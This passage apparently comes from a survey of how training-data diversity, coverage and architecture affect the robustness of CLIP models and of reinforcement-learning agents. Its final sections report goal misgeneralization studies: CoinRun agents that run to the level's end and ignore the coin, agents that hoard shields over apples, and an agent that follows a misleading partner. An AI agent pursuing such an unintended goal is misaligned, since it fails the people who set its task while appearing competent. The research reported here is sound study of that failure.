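Datasets also differ in how varied the pictures within each category are. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) took LAION images whose captions matched ImageNet categories and changed how closely the text had to match. A looser filter admits more varied pictures of each category. They trained CLIP models on each version, keeping the total at about 450,000 images.

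Web datasets have thousands of pictures of some categories and a handful of others, and models tend to do badly on the rare ones. Wen and colleagues found that when models were trained on the more varied versions, their accuracy on a category depended less on how common it was. This is a different sense of robustness from the one used so far, and they did not test whether diversity also helped with sketches or new backgrounds. A looser filter probably also admits more mislabeled pictures, so variety may not have been the only thing that changed.

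CLIP's contrastive training may help with rare categories, even if it does nothing for distribution shift. A batch of 1,024 images from ImageNet-Captions covers only about 600 of the 1,000 categories, so CLIP never has to choose among all of them at once. In the same study, Wen and colleagues made an ordinary classifier choose among a random subset of categories at each step, and common categories dominated its predictions much less.

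### The case for quantity and architecture

In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) dispute the view that only the training distribution matters. They note that much of the earlier work relied on models with low accuracy and assumed that the same linear trends would hold for accurate ones. To avoid this, they built JANuS, a collection of images with both labels and captions for only 100 ImageNet categories, on which even small training sets produce accurate models. They report average accuracy over four shifted tests instead of effective robustness, so their measure of robustness also rises when a model becomes more accurate overall.

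By this measure, more data helped a great deal. A ResNet-50 averaged 42% with about 120,000 images, 51% with twice as many, 66% with ten times as many and 70% with twenty times as many. Each increase, however, also brought in new sources, including LAION and YFCC. Their other results suggest that this mattered more than the numbers:

| Training data for ResNet-50 | Size relative to smallest set | Ordinary accuracy | Average shifted accuracy |
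|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 categories | 1 | 87.0% | 42.4% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 10 | 95.6% | 50.5% |
| JANuS, several sources | 10 | 90.8% | 65.5% |
| ImageNet, about 21,000 categories | 100 | 93.9% | 53.8% |

The model trained on JANuS was less accurate on the ordinary test than the two trained on larger versions of ImageNet, but it was 12 to 15 points more accurate on the shifted tests. Adding thousands of categories helped much less than adding pictures of the tested categories from other sources. This result fits Fang and colleagues' conclusion better than it fits an explanation based on quantity. The comparison doesn't isolate diversity, though, because JANuS also had many more pictures of each tested category.

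Feuer and colleagues have a stronger case on architecture. Among models trained only on ImageNet, a recent design called VOLO recognized 55% of sketches, while the older VGG-16 recognized 25%. In their survey of more than 650 models, larger networks were generally more robust. *Scaling (Down) CLIP* (Li, Xie and Cubuk, 2024) tested vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Larger ones did better on most shifted tests than smaller ones with the same ordinary accuracy. So it is too strong to say that architecture only moves models along the line.

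Still, training data can matter more than architecture. When both were trained on the same JANuS images, a small vision transformer averaged 46% on the shifted tests and a ResNet-50 averaged 66%. But the transformer reached 58% when trained on JANuS plus more YFCC images, while a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet images reached 42%, despite having nearly the same accuracy on unshifted images.

Li, Xie and Cubuk also found that more web data can be worse. They ranked 3.4 billion image-caption pairs by how well the caption matched the picture. One pass through the best-matched 40% gave higher ImageNet accuracy than one pass through all the pairs, despite far fewer training steps. But filtering further, to the best 20%, did worse than the best 40% for the same number of steps.

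### Language as a rival explanation

Language was a plausible cause of CLIP's robustness, because a caption can name the object, its parts and its surroundings, which might teach a model to tell them apart. Fang and colleagues' experiments count against this, and so do those of Feuer and colleagues. On JANuS, models trained with captions were never more robust than ones trained with labels, and were less robust on the larger training sets. A ResNet-50 trained with labels on 2.4 million images roughly matched OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, which had 400 million, on these tests. (JANuS contains only images gathered for the 100 tested categories, so this doesn't make it a replacement for CLIP.)

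In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO, which learns its features from images without captions or labels, on the same 10 million web images with the same architecture. They then fitted a simple classifier to each model's features. CLIP scored 65.8% on ImageNet and 53.0% on ImageNetV2, while DINO scored 66.4% and 53.5%. On a repeat of the CIFAR-10 test set, DINO lost slightly less accuracy than CLIP.

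However, these shifts are mild, and fitting a classifier on ImageNet tends to reduce CLIP's robustness, so the test could have missed an advantage for CLIP. Liu and colleagues also found that CLIP grouped images more by the kind of object, while DINO responded more to color and style. A model sensitive to style might do worse on paintings and sketches, but they did not test either. CLIP was much better at telling similar things apart, scoring 74.7% on identifying car models compared with DINO's 54.1%.

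In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with 2 billion web images. When used in a system that answers questions about pictures, image-only networks with 5 billion or more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) beat equally large CLIP models on average. Image-only networks trained on ImageNet were consistently worse and did not improve as they grew. This is good evidence that varied images can replace captions for general visual ability. But question answering isn't a test of distribution shift, and the web set was larger and more varied than ImageNet, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of variety.

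Language plays a smaller role in other results. Kempf and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures of styles as their CLIP models. The classifiers also gained from more styles, but CLIP remained consistently more robust, and the team suggests its richer captions may be the reason. The tasks differed slightly, because the classifiers used a merged list of 895 categories. Wen and colleagues found that more descriptive captions made CLIP depend less on how common a category was. Feuer and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Santurkar and others in which CLIP-style training beat an image-only method when the dataset was large and the captions were descriptive and consistent.

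The newer studies therefore still support the training distribution as the main cause of CLIP's robustness. They also suggest that language may be a minor cause rather than irrelevant, and that architecture matters more than Fang and colleagues concluded.

| Factor | Test | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | Random subsets of one source; JANuS at several sizes (Feuer and colleagues) | Subsets changed accuracy but not effective robustness. Larger versions of JANuS did better, but they also added sources. |
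| Training distribution | ImageNet-Captions against YFCC (Fang and colleagues); six web sources (Nguyen and colleagues) | The largest effect, but the best source depended on the shift. |
| Number of sources | Mixtures of two or six sources (Nguyen and colleagues) | Mixtures were less robust than the best single source for each shift. |
| Number of styles | Styles added at comparable dataset size (Kempf and colleagues) | Up 11 points on unseen sketches and 7 on clipart, with no gain on paintings. |
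| Variety within categories | Looser filter at fixed dataset size (Wen and colleagues) | Accuracy depended less on how common a category was. They did not test distribution shift. |
| Captions in training | Captions against labels or images alone (Fang and colleagues; Feuer and colleagues; Liu and colleagues) | Little or no benefit, though Kempf and colleagues found a consistent advantage for CLIP. |
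| Text prompts at test time | Over a hundred variations (Fang and colleagues) | No more benefit than from mixing in random guesses. |
| Contrastive loss | Image-only contrastive methods on ImageNet (Fang and colleagues) | Little or no effective robustness. |
| Architecture | Different networks on the same images (Feuer and colleagues) | Large differences in plain shifted accuracy, partly because some networks were more accurate overall. |

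## Testing on kinds of image removed from training

CLIP's training images could make it robust in two ways. Training on lions in many styles might teach a network the general skill of recognizing a lion in any style. Or the web might simply contain many sketches of lions, so a test on such sketches presents nothing new. To find out which, researchers remove a kind of image from the training data, train a new model, and test it on that kind of image.

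### Deleting near-duplicates of the test images

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) first examined the most obvious form of coverage, training images that closely resemble the test images. It measured the similarity of two images by running both through a trained CLIP model and comparing the resulting lists of numbers. LAION had near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set had near-duplicates of only 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognized up to 69% of test sketches that had a duplicate in the training data, but only 35% of those with no close match.

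The team then deleted the close matches. For each test image *t*, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and recorded its similarity, *s*(*t*). They removed every LAION image whose similarity to *t* was greater than *s*(*t*), so that LAION no longer had anything closer to the test than ImageNet did. For ImageNet-Sketch this took out 8.3 million of about 200 million images. (They had added ImageNet's training pictures to LAION beforehand, so that the closest remaining match would be the same for both.)

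Removing near-duplicates from the training data lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet alone, with the same ordinary accuracy, would score about 14%. Near-duplicates therefore accounted for about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage over such a model, and the team concluded that the scale and diversity of CLIP's data had led it to learn features that generalize.

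They also pointed out a gap in this argument. Their method deletes the training images most similar to a test sketch of a dog but leaves sketches of cats, chairs and everything else, so the model could still learn from those what sketches look like.

### Deleting every drawing

Mayilvahanan and colleagues closed the gap a year later with a study of domain contamination. They wanted a web-scale training set with no drawings, so they had to sort 200 million images.

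They first labeled 19,000 random LAION images by hand, mainly by texture. A picture that kept its fine-grained texture counted as natural, even if blurry or watermarked. One with flat or simplified texture, such as a sketch, painting or cartoon, counted as a rendition. Mixed cases, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible arm, counted as ambiguous. They then trained classifiers on these labels and made them strict enough that about 98% of the validation images a classifier accepted belonged to its domain.

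With such caution, the classifier for natural images found only 41% of them in the validation set, and the one for renditions found 35%. The team could lose photographs without harm, but drawings left in the photograph set would spoil the experiment. They kept 57 million natural images, called LAION-Natural, and 16 million renditions, called LAION-Rendition, and set aside the other 127 million. At 98% precision, a million or so of the "natural" images may still be something else. Any drawings among them would make the model trained on LAION-Natural look better at renditions than it should.

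According to the same classifiers, at least 6.4% of the images left in the 2023 training set after close matches to all the tests were removed, or 12 million images, were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet. So the earlier comparison had matched the two datasets on their closest images but left one with far more renditions.

The test sets also mixed different kinds of image. Of 1,000 pictures from ImageNet-R that the team labeled by hand, 859 were clear renditions, and 101 of 1,000 "paintings" from DomainNet counted as natural images. The team therefore filtered the test sets with the same classifiers. The table shows average accuracy on the filtered test sets for four CLIP models, each trained on 57 million images.

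| Training images | Tests on photographs | Tests on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million photographs replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing less than a quarter of the photographs more than doubled accuracy on renditions and cost less than a point on photographs. (On the uncleaned tests the photograph-only model scored 22.0%, so stray photographs had been flattering it by about 4 points.)

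Training on more photographs did not make up for the missing renditions. The team trained models on 16, 30, 45 and 57 million photographs and divided each model's accuracy by that of a model trained on an equally large random sample of LAION. On most of the cleaned rendition tests, the ratio was around 0.4 at every size. It should have risen toward 1 if a large enough variety of photographs taught a network to handle drawings. The team expects the ratio to stay about the same for larger datasets. That is plausible, but their largest dataset was less than four times the size of their smallest, and OpenAI's CLIP was trained on 400 million images.

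On photographs, the ratio was about 1 or slightly higher. The models trained only on photographs also had about the same effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A as models trained on ordinary LAION data. This is evidence against the idea that variety in training images teaches a general skill. If cartoons and paintings had taught CLIP to ignore irrelevant details of all kinds, removing those images from training should also have hurt its performance on photographs of objects from odd viewpoints or in cluttered rooms.

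The team didn't match the objects in the two sets, which is a weakness of the experiment. Web drawings may show different things from web photographs, so the replacement may have changed the objects in the training data as well as the styles. This probably doesn't explain most of the 23-point gain, though, because accuracy on photographs barely moved.

*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) addresses the same problem without training CLIP again from scratch. It assumes that CLIP has probably seen most existing domains, and makes the model forget some of them through "unlearning", which alters a finished model to remove what it learned from chosen data. The results suggest that genuinely unseen domains need different methods of further training. However, a model that has forgotten sketches may differ from one that never saw any.

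### What photographs contribute

The models did learn something about drawings from photographs. An accuracy of 17.8% is poor, but random guessing on these tests would get less than 1%.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also started with fixed sets of photographs and gradually added renditions. Models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Presumably they had already learned what the objects look like from the photographs and only needed to connect that knowledge to a new style. Still, adding a few renditions improved accuracy on renditions more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

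At every size tested, with the total number of images fixed, a mixture of one to three photographs per rendition gave the best overall accuracy on the two kinds of test. LAION has roughly four photographs per rendition, as counted by the classifiers at their ordinary, less cautious settings, so it is close to the best mixture, at least for these tests.

### Keeping the other styles

Deleting every rendition removes both the style used in the test and the variety that the other styles provide. So we can't tell from the 23-point difference whether a model trained on cartoons and paintings but no sketches would generalize to sketches. Testing that requires deleting only the sketches from the training data.

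Kempf and colleagues did this in the experiment described earlier. Accuracy on sketches of 15 kinds of object was 19.5% when training used almost only photographs, 30.1% when four other styles were added, and 44.3% when training also included sketches of the tested objects. Training always included the tested objects in some other style. For example, a model tested on sketches of lions had seen lions in photographs, clipart, paintings, infographics and doodles.

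Training on a variety of styles helped only when the training data lacked the style used in the test. When training included photographs and sketches of the tested objects, but none of the other four styles, accuracy on sketches was 50.3%, compared with 44.3% when training included all the styles. The same pattern held for every other test style. The team kept the size of the dataset fixed, so each added style replaced images that were more useful for the test. Developers should therefore collect images in the style the model will face if they know it, and in a variety of styles if they don't.

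Restoring only some of the missing images did not close the gap either. When the team put back between 5% and 80% of the sketches of the tested objects, accuracy rose roughly in proportion, but it reached its maximum only with all of them.

### When partial exposure backfires

As described earlier, adding sketches of 330 other objects slightly lowered accuracy on sketches of the 15 tested ones, probably because the models learned that sketches never show a tested object. In the factorization from the first section, the added sketches raise p(sketch) above zero but leave p(lion | sketch) at zero.

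To see how much the competing objects mattered, Kempf and colleagues added sketches of objects that were not possible test answers and varied how many of the 330 appeared as sketches. Accuracy mostly rose as they removed sketches of competing objects. Ordinary classifiers, trained on category labels, showed the same pattern. Their accuracy on the test sketches was 27.4% with no sketches in training, 22.2% with sketches of competing objects, and 30.1% with sketches of objects that could not be answers.

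With a large web dataset, adding the competing sketches lowered accuracy only when the four other styles were absent. The dataset's 12 million images already included many sketches and clipart pictures. Adding only the competing sketches to them lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 41.7%, but when the training data also included the four other styles, adding the sketches raised it slightly, from 51.2% to 51.7%. The team attributes the absence of harm to the web images, which probably include drawings of many objects that aren't among the answers. But the web images were also present when accuracy fell, so they can't be the whole explanation.

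CLIP also had its clearest advantage over ordinary classifiers under partial exposure. The team's plots of effective robustness favor CLIP, but the accuracy results are more mixed. When the test style was completely absent from training, the classifiers scored higher on four of the five styles, and CLIP led only on sketches. When training included the test style for other objects, CLIP led by 6 points on both sketches and paintings and by 3 on clipart. Besides the richer captions mentioned earlier, CLIP's training method may help. An ordinary classifier compares every sketch with all the categories, so each sketch of another object also trains it not to label sketches as lions. CLIP compares a picture only with the captions in the same batch, and many batches may have no caption about a lion.

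### Why doodles fail

Kempf and colleagues first looked at the captions to explain why models recognized almost no doodles of objects that appeared in training only in other styles. Half of the added captions named the style, as in "a doodle of a lion", which might have led CLIP to represent doodles separately from other images. Doodles did form a cluster far from all other images in CLIP's final output. The team then trained a model whose captions for the added images never mentioned style. This moved doodles closer to other images, but accuracy on doodles of objects whose doodles were left out of training fell from 1.7% to 0.7%.

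They then looked at the steps that lead to the output. For each object in each style, they estimated how much setting each neuron to zero would change CLIP's score for the right answer, and kept the 10% of neurons with the largest effect in each layer. They also traced which earlier neurons fed these most strongly. They compared the resulting rough wiring diagram for recognizing, say, a lion in clipart with the diagrams for lions in other styles. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.22 for doodles and 0.27 for the other styles.

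Their explanation is that CLIP learns a partly separate procedure for doodles, which works for objects that have doodles in the training data. It fails for lions, which the model has seen only in other styles, because it makes too little use of what the model learned from those styles. In a different set of models, training on more styles increased the overlap between the features that CLIP used for the same object in different styles, by 4 points for sketches and 7 for clipart. That fits the explanation, but it is only a correlation. A gap of 0.05 is small, and doodles are a single style that differs from the others in many ways. Nobody in this study tested whether forcing a network to share more of its procedure across styles makes it recognize more doodles.

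Generated images have the same problem. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) started with 20 photographs per category from DomainNet and added generated images, using prompts such as "a sketch image of a lion". The resulting classifiers improved considerably on real clipart, paintings and sketches but only a little on doodles, probably because the generator can't produce anything close to them. The prompts named the test styles and the generator could already imitate them, so the training data covered those styles indirectly. The gains therefore don't show generalization to unseen styles, even though the classifiers never saw a real sketch.

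### How often a concept appears

Coverage is also a matter of degree, since a dataset may have one picture of a thing or a million. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu et al., 2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 existing tests appeared in the training data of CLIP models and image generators. Most of the concepts were objects. An image counted only if its caption mentioned the concept and an automatic tagger also found it in the picture.

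Accuracy on a concept rose in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency *f*:

accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* · log₁₀ *f*.

By the formula, going from 100 pictures of a rare object to 1,000 therefore raises accuracy on it about as much as going from 100,000 pictures of a common object to a million. This makes it hard to improve CLIP just by enlarging its dataset, since each further gain of the same size takes ten times as many images. It is also a good reason to spread a fixed number of images more evenly across objects.

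The trend could be a side effect of similarity, because a concept with more training images is more likely to have some that resemble the test images. To check, the team removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a set of 200 million and trained again. Accuracy dropped substantially, but frequency still predicted which concepts a model would do well on. Frequency also predicted this for models trained on 30 million artificial images with a different mix of concepts.

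Udandarao and colleagues also built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. The 40 CLIP models tested scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. Rarity may not be the only reason, because rare concepts often require finer distinctions, such as telling a wormsnake from other snakes. The gap was smaller for better models. Among the larger ones, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

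Adding more web data won't necessarily make rare concepts less rare. Concept frequencies were correlated across the four CLIP training sets, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97, even though different teams had collected and filtered the sets in different ways. A second web dataset therefore mostly adds pictures of things that are common in the first.

### New combinations of familiar things

No dataset can include every combination of objects, colors and settings, so a useful model has to handle combinations it has never seen. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether CLIP can do this. They took two standard collections of captioned photographs and selected cases where every object had appeared in CLIP's training data but the full set had never appeared together. CLIP then had to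 find the right photograph for a caption, or the right caption for a photograph.

The model did almost as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. Its success also depended on how often each object appeared in training. The team averaged the objects' frequencies with a geometric mean, which for two objects is √(*f*₁ · *f*₂). If one object has a million training images and the other has 100, the average is only 10,000, because a rare object lowers a geometric mean sharply. This average predicted success on both new and familiar combinations.

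This is good evidence that CLIP can recognize objects without the things they usually appear with, but the test is fairly easy. A system could find a picture of a dog and a piano by looking for each separately, without understanding how they relate. The definition of "new" is also generous, because a photograph of six objects counts as new if the full set has never occurred before, even if every pair has. By this standard, 89 to 98% of the cases in the photograph-to-caption test were new combinations.

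Combining two properties of a *single* object is harder. Uselis and colleagues, whose networks needed more than about three quarters of all combinations before they handled most of the rest well, looked inside the networks to find out why. They checked whether the features for a combination were simply the sum of a part for each property:

*u*(red, square) = *u*(red) + *u*(square).

A network with this structure can work out combinations it has never seen. Suppose it has learned from green squares, red circles and red squares. Then

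*u*(green, circle) = *u*(green, square) + *u*(red, circle) − *u*(red, square),

because the contributions of red and square cancel. The team proved that if the structure is exact, and the parts are sufficiently independent of one another, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others. With ten colors and ten shapes, that means 20 of the 100 pairings.

The networks acquired this structure only when their training was very diverse. With less than about 10% of the combinations in training, their features did not reliably identify the color or the shape. With 25 to 75%, the features contained all the information, but accuracy on unseen combinations was only 60 to 80%. The sums became a good approximation above about 75%. So a network with the right structure can generalize from very few combinations, but networks need a great many to acquire that structure. These results are,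 if anything, optimistic, because the team used test scores to choose the best version of each network.

Large pretrained models have some of this structure. Uselis and colleagues used two combinations per value to estimate the parts from the features of CLIP and DINOv2, a newer version of DINO. In every dataset, at least one of the models exceeded 90% accuracy on some property. CLIP was best with color and DINOv2 with shape and orientation, but neither came close to perfect accuracy across all properties and datasets. Web data may be too sparse for models to learn the rest, since LAION has few or no examples of many plausible pairings, such as a melted apple.

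### How much is coverage

The experiments by Kempf and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the effect of variety alone. The middle column below shows the change in accuracy from adding the four other styles to a training set made up almost entirely of photographs. The last column shows the further gain from also including the test style, with images of the tested objects in that style.

| Test style | Other styles added | Test style also included |
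|---|---|---|
| Sketches | +10.6 points | +14.2 points |
| Clipart | +7.1 | +9.2 |
| Infographics | +1.8 | +5.2 |
| Paintings | −0.3 | +8.0 |
| Doodles | +4.0 | +46.7 |

Across the first four styles, transfer from other styles accounted for about a third of the total gain, and coverage accounted for the rest. Including doodles lowers the share from transfer to about a fifth.

The model trained on sketches of objects that could not be answers allows a finer breakdown for sketches. Of the 24.8-point gap between the photograph-only model and the best model in the table, about 10.6 points came from other styles, 6.8 from learning what sketches look like, and 7.4 from sketches of the tested objects. This would explain why the two studies by Mayilvahanan and colleagues seemed to conflict. Deleting near-duplicates removed only part of the last contribution, so accuracy barely fell, whereas deleting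 every rendition removed all three contributions.

These shares come from 15 kinds of object and training sets of around half a million images, and they depend on the base training set. When the base was 12 million web images, adding the other styles helped much less on sketches, though it still added 6.5 points on clipart. The shares also don't cover changes of camera, place or viewpoint, since none of these studies removed the relevant photographs from training. Kempf and colleagues propose sorting LAION by individual style to repeat their experiment at a larger scale, but they lacked the computing power to do it.

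## Agents trained in simulated worlds

In a simulator, researchers choose which objects exist, where each one stands and what the agent sees, and they can generate as much experience as their computers allow. With web images, they can only filter what people happened to photograph or draw. Agents in simulated worlds usually learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions, receives a reward when it does what its designers want, and gradually comes to favor the actions that led to reward.

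### The same network with different experience

In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) kept an agent's network the same and changed its experience. The agent saw a simulated room, received a short written instruction, and chose from 26 actions for moving, looking and handling objects. In one task it learned to find 43 objects by name and to lift 31 of them. When told to lift one of the other 12, it succeeded almost every time. This is an easy kind of compositional generalization, since lifting in this simulator hardly depends on an object's shape.

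The word "not" was harder. The room contained two objects, and the agent had to find the one that was, for example, "not a box." The team trained the agent on plain instructions for every object but on negated instructions for only some, then tested negation on eight of the others. After practicing negation with 6 words, the agent followed 40% of the new instructions, worse than chance. With 40 words it followed 60%, and with 100 words 78%. Hill and colleagues suspect that with few words the agent learned each negated instruction as a list of the other training objects, instead of learning what "not" does.

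The agent already followed all its training instructions, so more practice with the same six words would probably not have helped. This makes the result better evidence for variety than one from simply enlarging a dataset. But the 100 words were largely furniture and appliances that the smaller sets lacked, rather than an expanded version of a smaller set, so the kinds of object changed along with their number.

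| Task | Experience | Familiar cases | Held-out cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 6 words | 100% | 40% |
| Negation | 40 words | 97% | 60% |
| Negation | 100 words | 91% | 78% |
| Putting objects on a bed | Grid seen from above | 99% | 40% |
| Putting objects on a bed | Grid centered on the agent | 93% | 60% |
| Putting objects on a bed | 3D room | 99% | 63% |
| Finding a color and shape | Grid seen from above | 99% | 91% |
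| Finding a color and shape | 3D room | 98% | 97% |
| Choosing a color and shape | Still images | 95% | 80% |
| Choosing a color and shape | Moving agent | 100% | 100% |

In the "putting" task, the agent practiced placing three objects on a bed and lifting seven others, and then had to place those seven on the bed. It did much better in a 3D room than in a flat grid seen from above, but most of that gain came from centering the view on the agent rather than from richer experience. In the flat grid, centering the view raised success from 40% to 60%. Centering also hid part of the room, but the agent still scored 64% when the centered view was large enough to show everything.

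With a centered view, the agent always appears in the same place on the screen, so standing beside the bed looks the same wherever the bed is, and the network doesn't have to learn that these situations are equivalent. This is closer to a change of architecture than to an increase in variety. The number of objects seems to have mattered more than the third dimension. In a similar 3D task, an agent that practiced placing about 20 objects succeeded with over 90% of new ones.

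Letting the agent move also helped. Nearly the same network learned to choose one of two objects, such as a red ball, either by classifying a still image or by walking up to the object. On new combinations of color and shape, the classifier scored 80% and the agent 100%. Hill and colleagues credit the agent's many views of each object, which act like extra training images. However, the agent also got closer views during the test, and the classifier made mistakes even on familiar combinations, so some of its errors may come from difficulty seeing distant objects.

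The samples are small, with five agents per condition in the comparisons of grids and rooms. The difference between 91% and 97% on color and shape could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20).

### Generating levels by program

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) separates variety from quantity more directly, by fixing the amount of practice and changing only the number of different situations. It uses Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games. The levels are *procedurally generated*, meaning that a program builds each one from random numbers, varying the layout, the graphics, and where and when enemies appear.

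Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, always for 200 million time steps, and tested them on new levels. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did far better on those levels than on new ones. The gap closed as the number of levels grew, though in some games this took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, a larger training set eventually raised scores on the training levels too. They suggest that a wide mix of levels serves as a curriculum, with easier levels preparing the agent for harder ones.

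In another experiment, agents played the levels in a fixed order and went back to the first whenever they failed. They became competent at the first several levels, but when the team picked levels at random, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing general. Network size mattered as well as variety, since larger networks generalized better from the same 500 levels.

This is strong evidence that variety helps, and Procgen isolates the effect of variety better than most of the image studies do. But the generalization is in-distribution, because the same program generates the training and test levels. An agent that performs as well on the test levels as on the training levels has learned to handle whatever that program produces, and it can exploit any regularity in the program.

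### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, which is also one of the Procgen games. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In ordinary levels the coin is always at the far right, so an agent can earn full reward either by seeking the coin or by running to the end of the level. Adding more ordinary levels won't distinguish the two rules.

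Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on this game and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. An agent can collect the coin by accident because it often lies on the way to the end, and the small difference between the two agents may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

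Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. It is the same failure as in the stars and moons example, but in an agent rather than a classifier. Training on 100,000 levels with varied terrain made the agent good at running and jumping through unfamiliar terrain, but taught it almost nothing about the coin, because the coin's position didn't vary.

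"Run to the end" is an imprecise description of what the network learned, because two parts of it had learned different shortcuts from the same levels. The part that predicts future reward gave its highest predictions when the agent was next to the wall at the end of the level. But when the team made the wall passable, the part that chooses actions took the agent straight through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall.

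A little variation in the coin's position fixed most of the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior, and more randomization helped further. The agent had little reward to gain by changing. If an agent that ignores the coin still gets it in about 55% of the altered levels, it misses 45% of 2% of the total reward, which is less than 1%.

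Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with ten separately trained agents per condition. Agents trained with the coin placed at random within the last fifth of each level could find coins anywhere. This is better evidence for robust generalization than the 2% result, because most of the test positions were absent from training. Varying the coin's position slightly helped more than adding levels without that variation.

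A little variation isn't always enough. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. The team then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and steadily enlarged the region, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. They don't explain why this result differs from CoinRun's. When the region is small, an agent that heads for the corner ends up near the cheese anyway, so it may have little left to learn.

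Agents can also generalize badly when their training data contains the relevant information. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples in a small world with monsters, where shields gave protection but no reward. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields made sense. In episodes of 200 steps, the same agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Their training had distinguished the two, since they had received rewards for apples and never for shields, but a preference for shields had lost them little reward in short episodes. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, which had experienced a world without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on episodes of 200.

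In the same study, an agent learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it anyway, even though it could observe the penalties it was accumulating. The obvious remedy is to vary the partner's reliability during training, but designers have to think to include that variation.

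### Domain randomization

Engineers often break such correlations on purpose. In *domain randomization*, they vary factors that should not affect the agent's behavior, such as wall colors, lighting, camera position, or the exact weight and friction of objects. Roboticists hope that the real world will then look to the robot like one more variation.

In the earlier notation, where *y* is the right answer and *a* is another attribute, the simulator draws *a* at random in each episode without regard to *y*, so that

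p(*y* | *a*) = p(*y*).

A rule that relies on *a* then earns no extra reward. Moving the coin around a level is domain randomization with a single factor.

Randomization works only on the factors that designers choose to vary. Procgen randomized layouts, graphics and enemies but left the coin in one place. Designers also have to know which factors are irrelevant, and they may not be able to tell from the training task. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to seek yellow things or lines, and its training was consistent with both. Randomizing the color would have taught it to seek lines, while randomizing the shape would have taught it to seek yellow things.

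### Varying the task as well as the world

In Procgen the levels vary but each game has one goal. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Open-Ended Learning Team, Stooke and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepMind's XLand, which varies the goals too. A task combines a 3D landscape, a game, and the other players. A program builds the landscape from tiles and ramps, and builds each player's goal from simple statements, such as "the purple sphere is near the opponent", joined by "and", "or" and "not". The team calculates that there are more than 10¹⁶ layouts of a nine-by-nine landscape and more than 10³⁷ games for two players. The controls, the physics, and the small set of object shapes and colors never change.

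Most tasks drawn at random from such a huge space are too easy or too hard to learn from, so XLand tests each candidate task before using it. It accepts a task only if three conditions hold:

- The agent seldom gets a high score.
- The agent nearly always beats a player that acts at random.
- The random player does badly.

The thresholds change during training, so the tasks become harder as the agent improves. The team compares this with OpenAI's 2019 robot hand project, in which a simulator's settings adjusted automatically as the hand learned to solve a Rubik's cube.

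The researchers kept the test worlds and games out of training, along with 42 hand-written tasks, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. The final agent scored in every automatically generated test task that a person could solve, though a moment of reward in a two-minute game was enough to count. On a selection of the hand-written tasks, it averaged 39% of the theoretical maximum with no practice and 77% after about 30 minutes of further training on each. A new agent given the same 30 minutes reached about 9%. So broad training helped the agent learn tasks that it could not yet do well.

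But breadth wasn't enough by itself. When the team drew tasks from the same space without the filter, performance on the harder test tasks fell by about 65%. Replacing a part of the network designed around the structure of XLand's goals lowered performance by about 30%. The filter adds no tasks to the space, so an agent can have a huge variety of tasks available and still learn little if most of them come at the wrong time.

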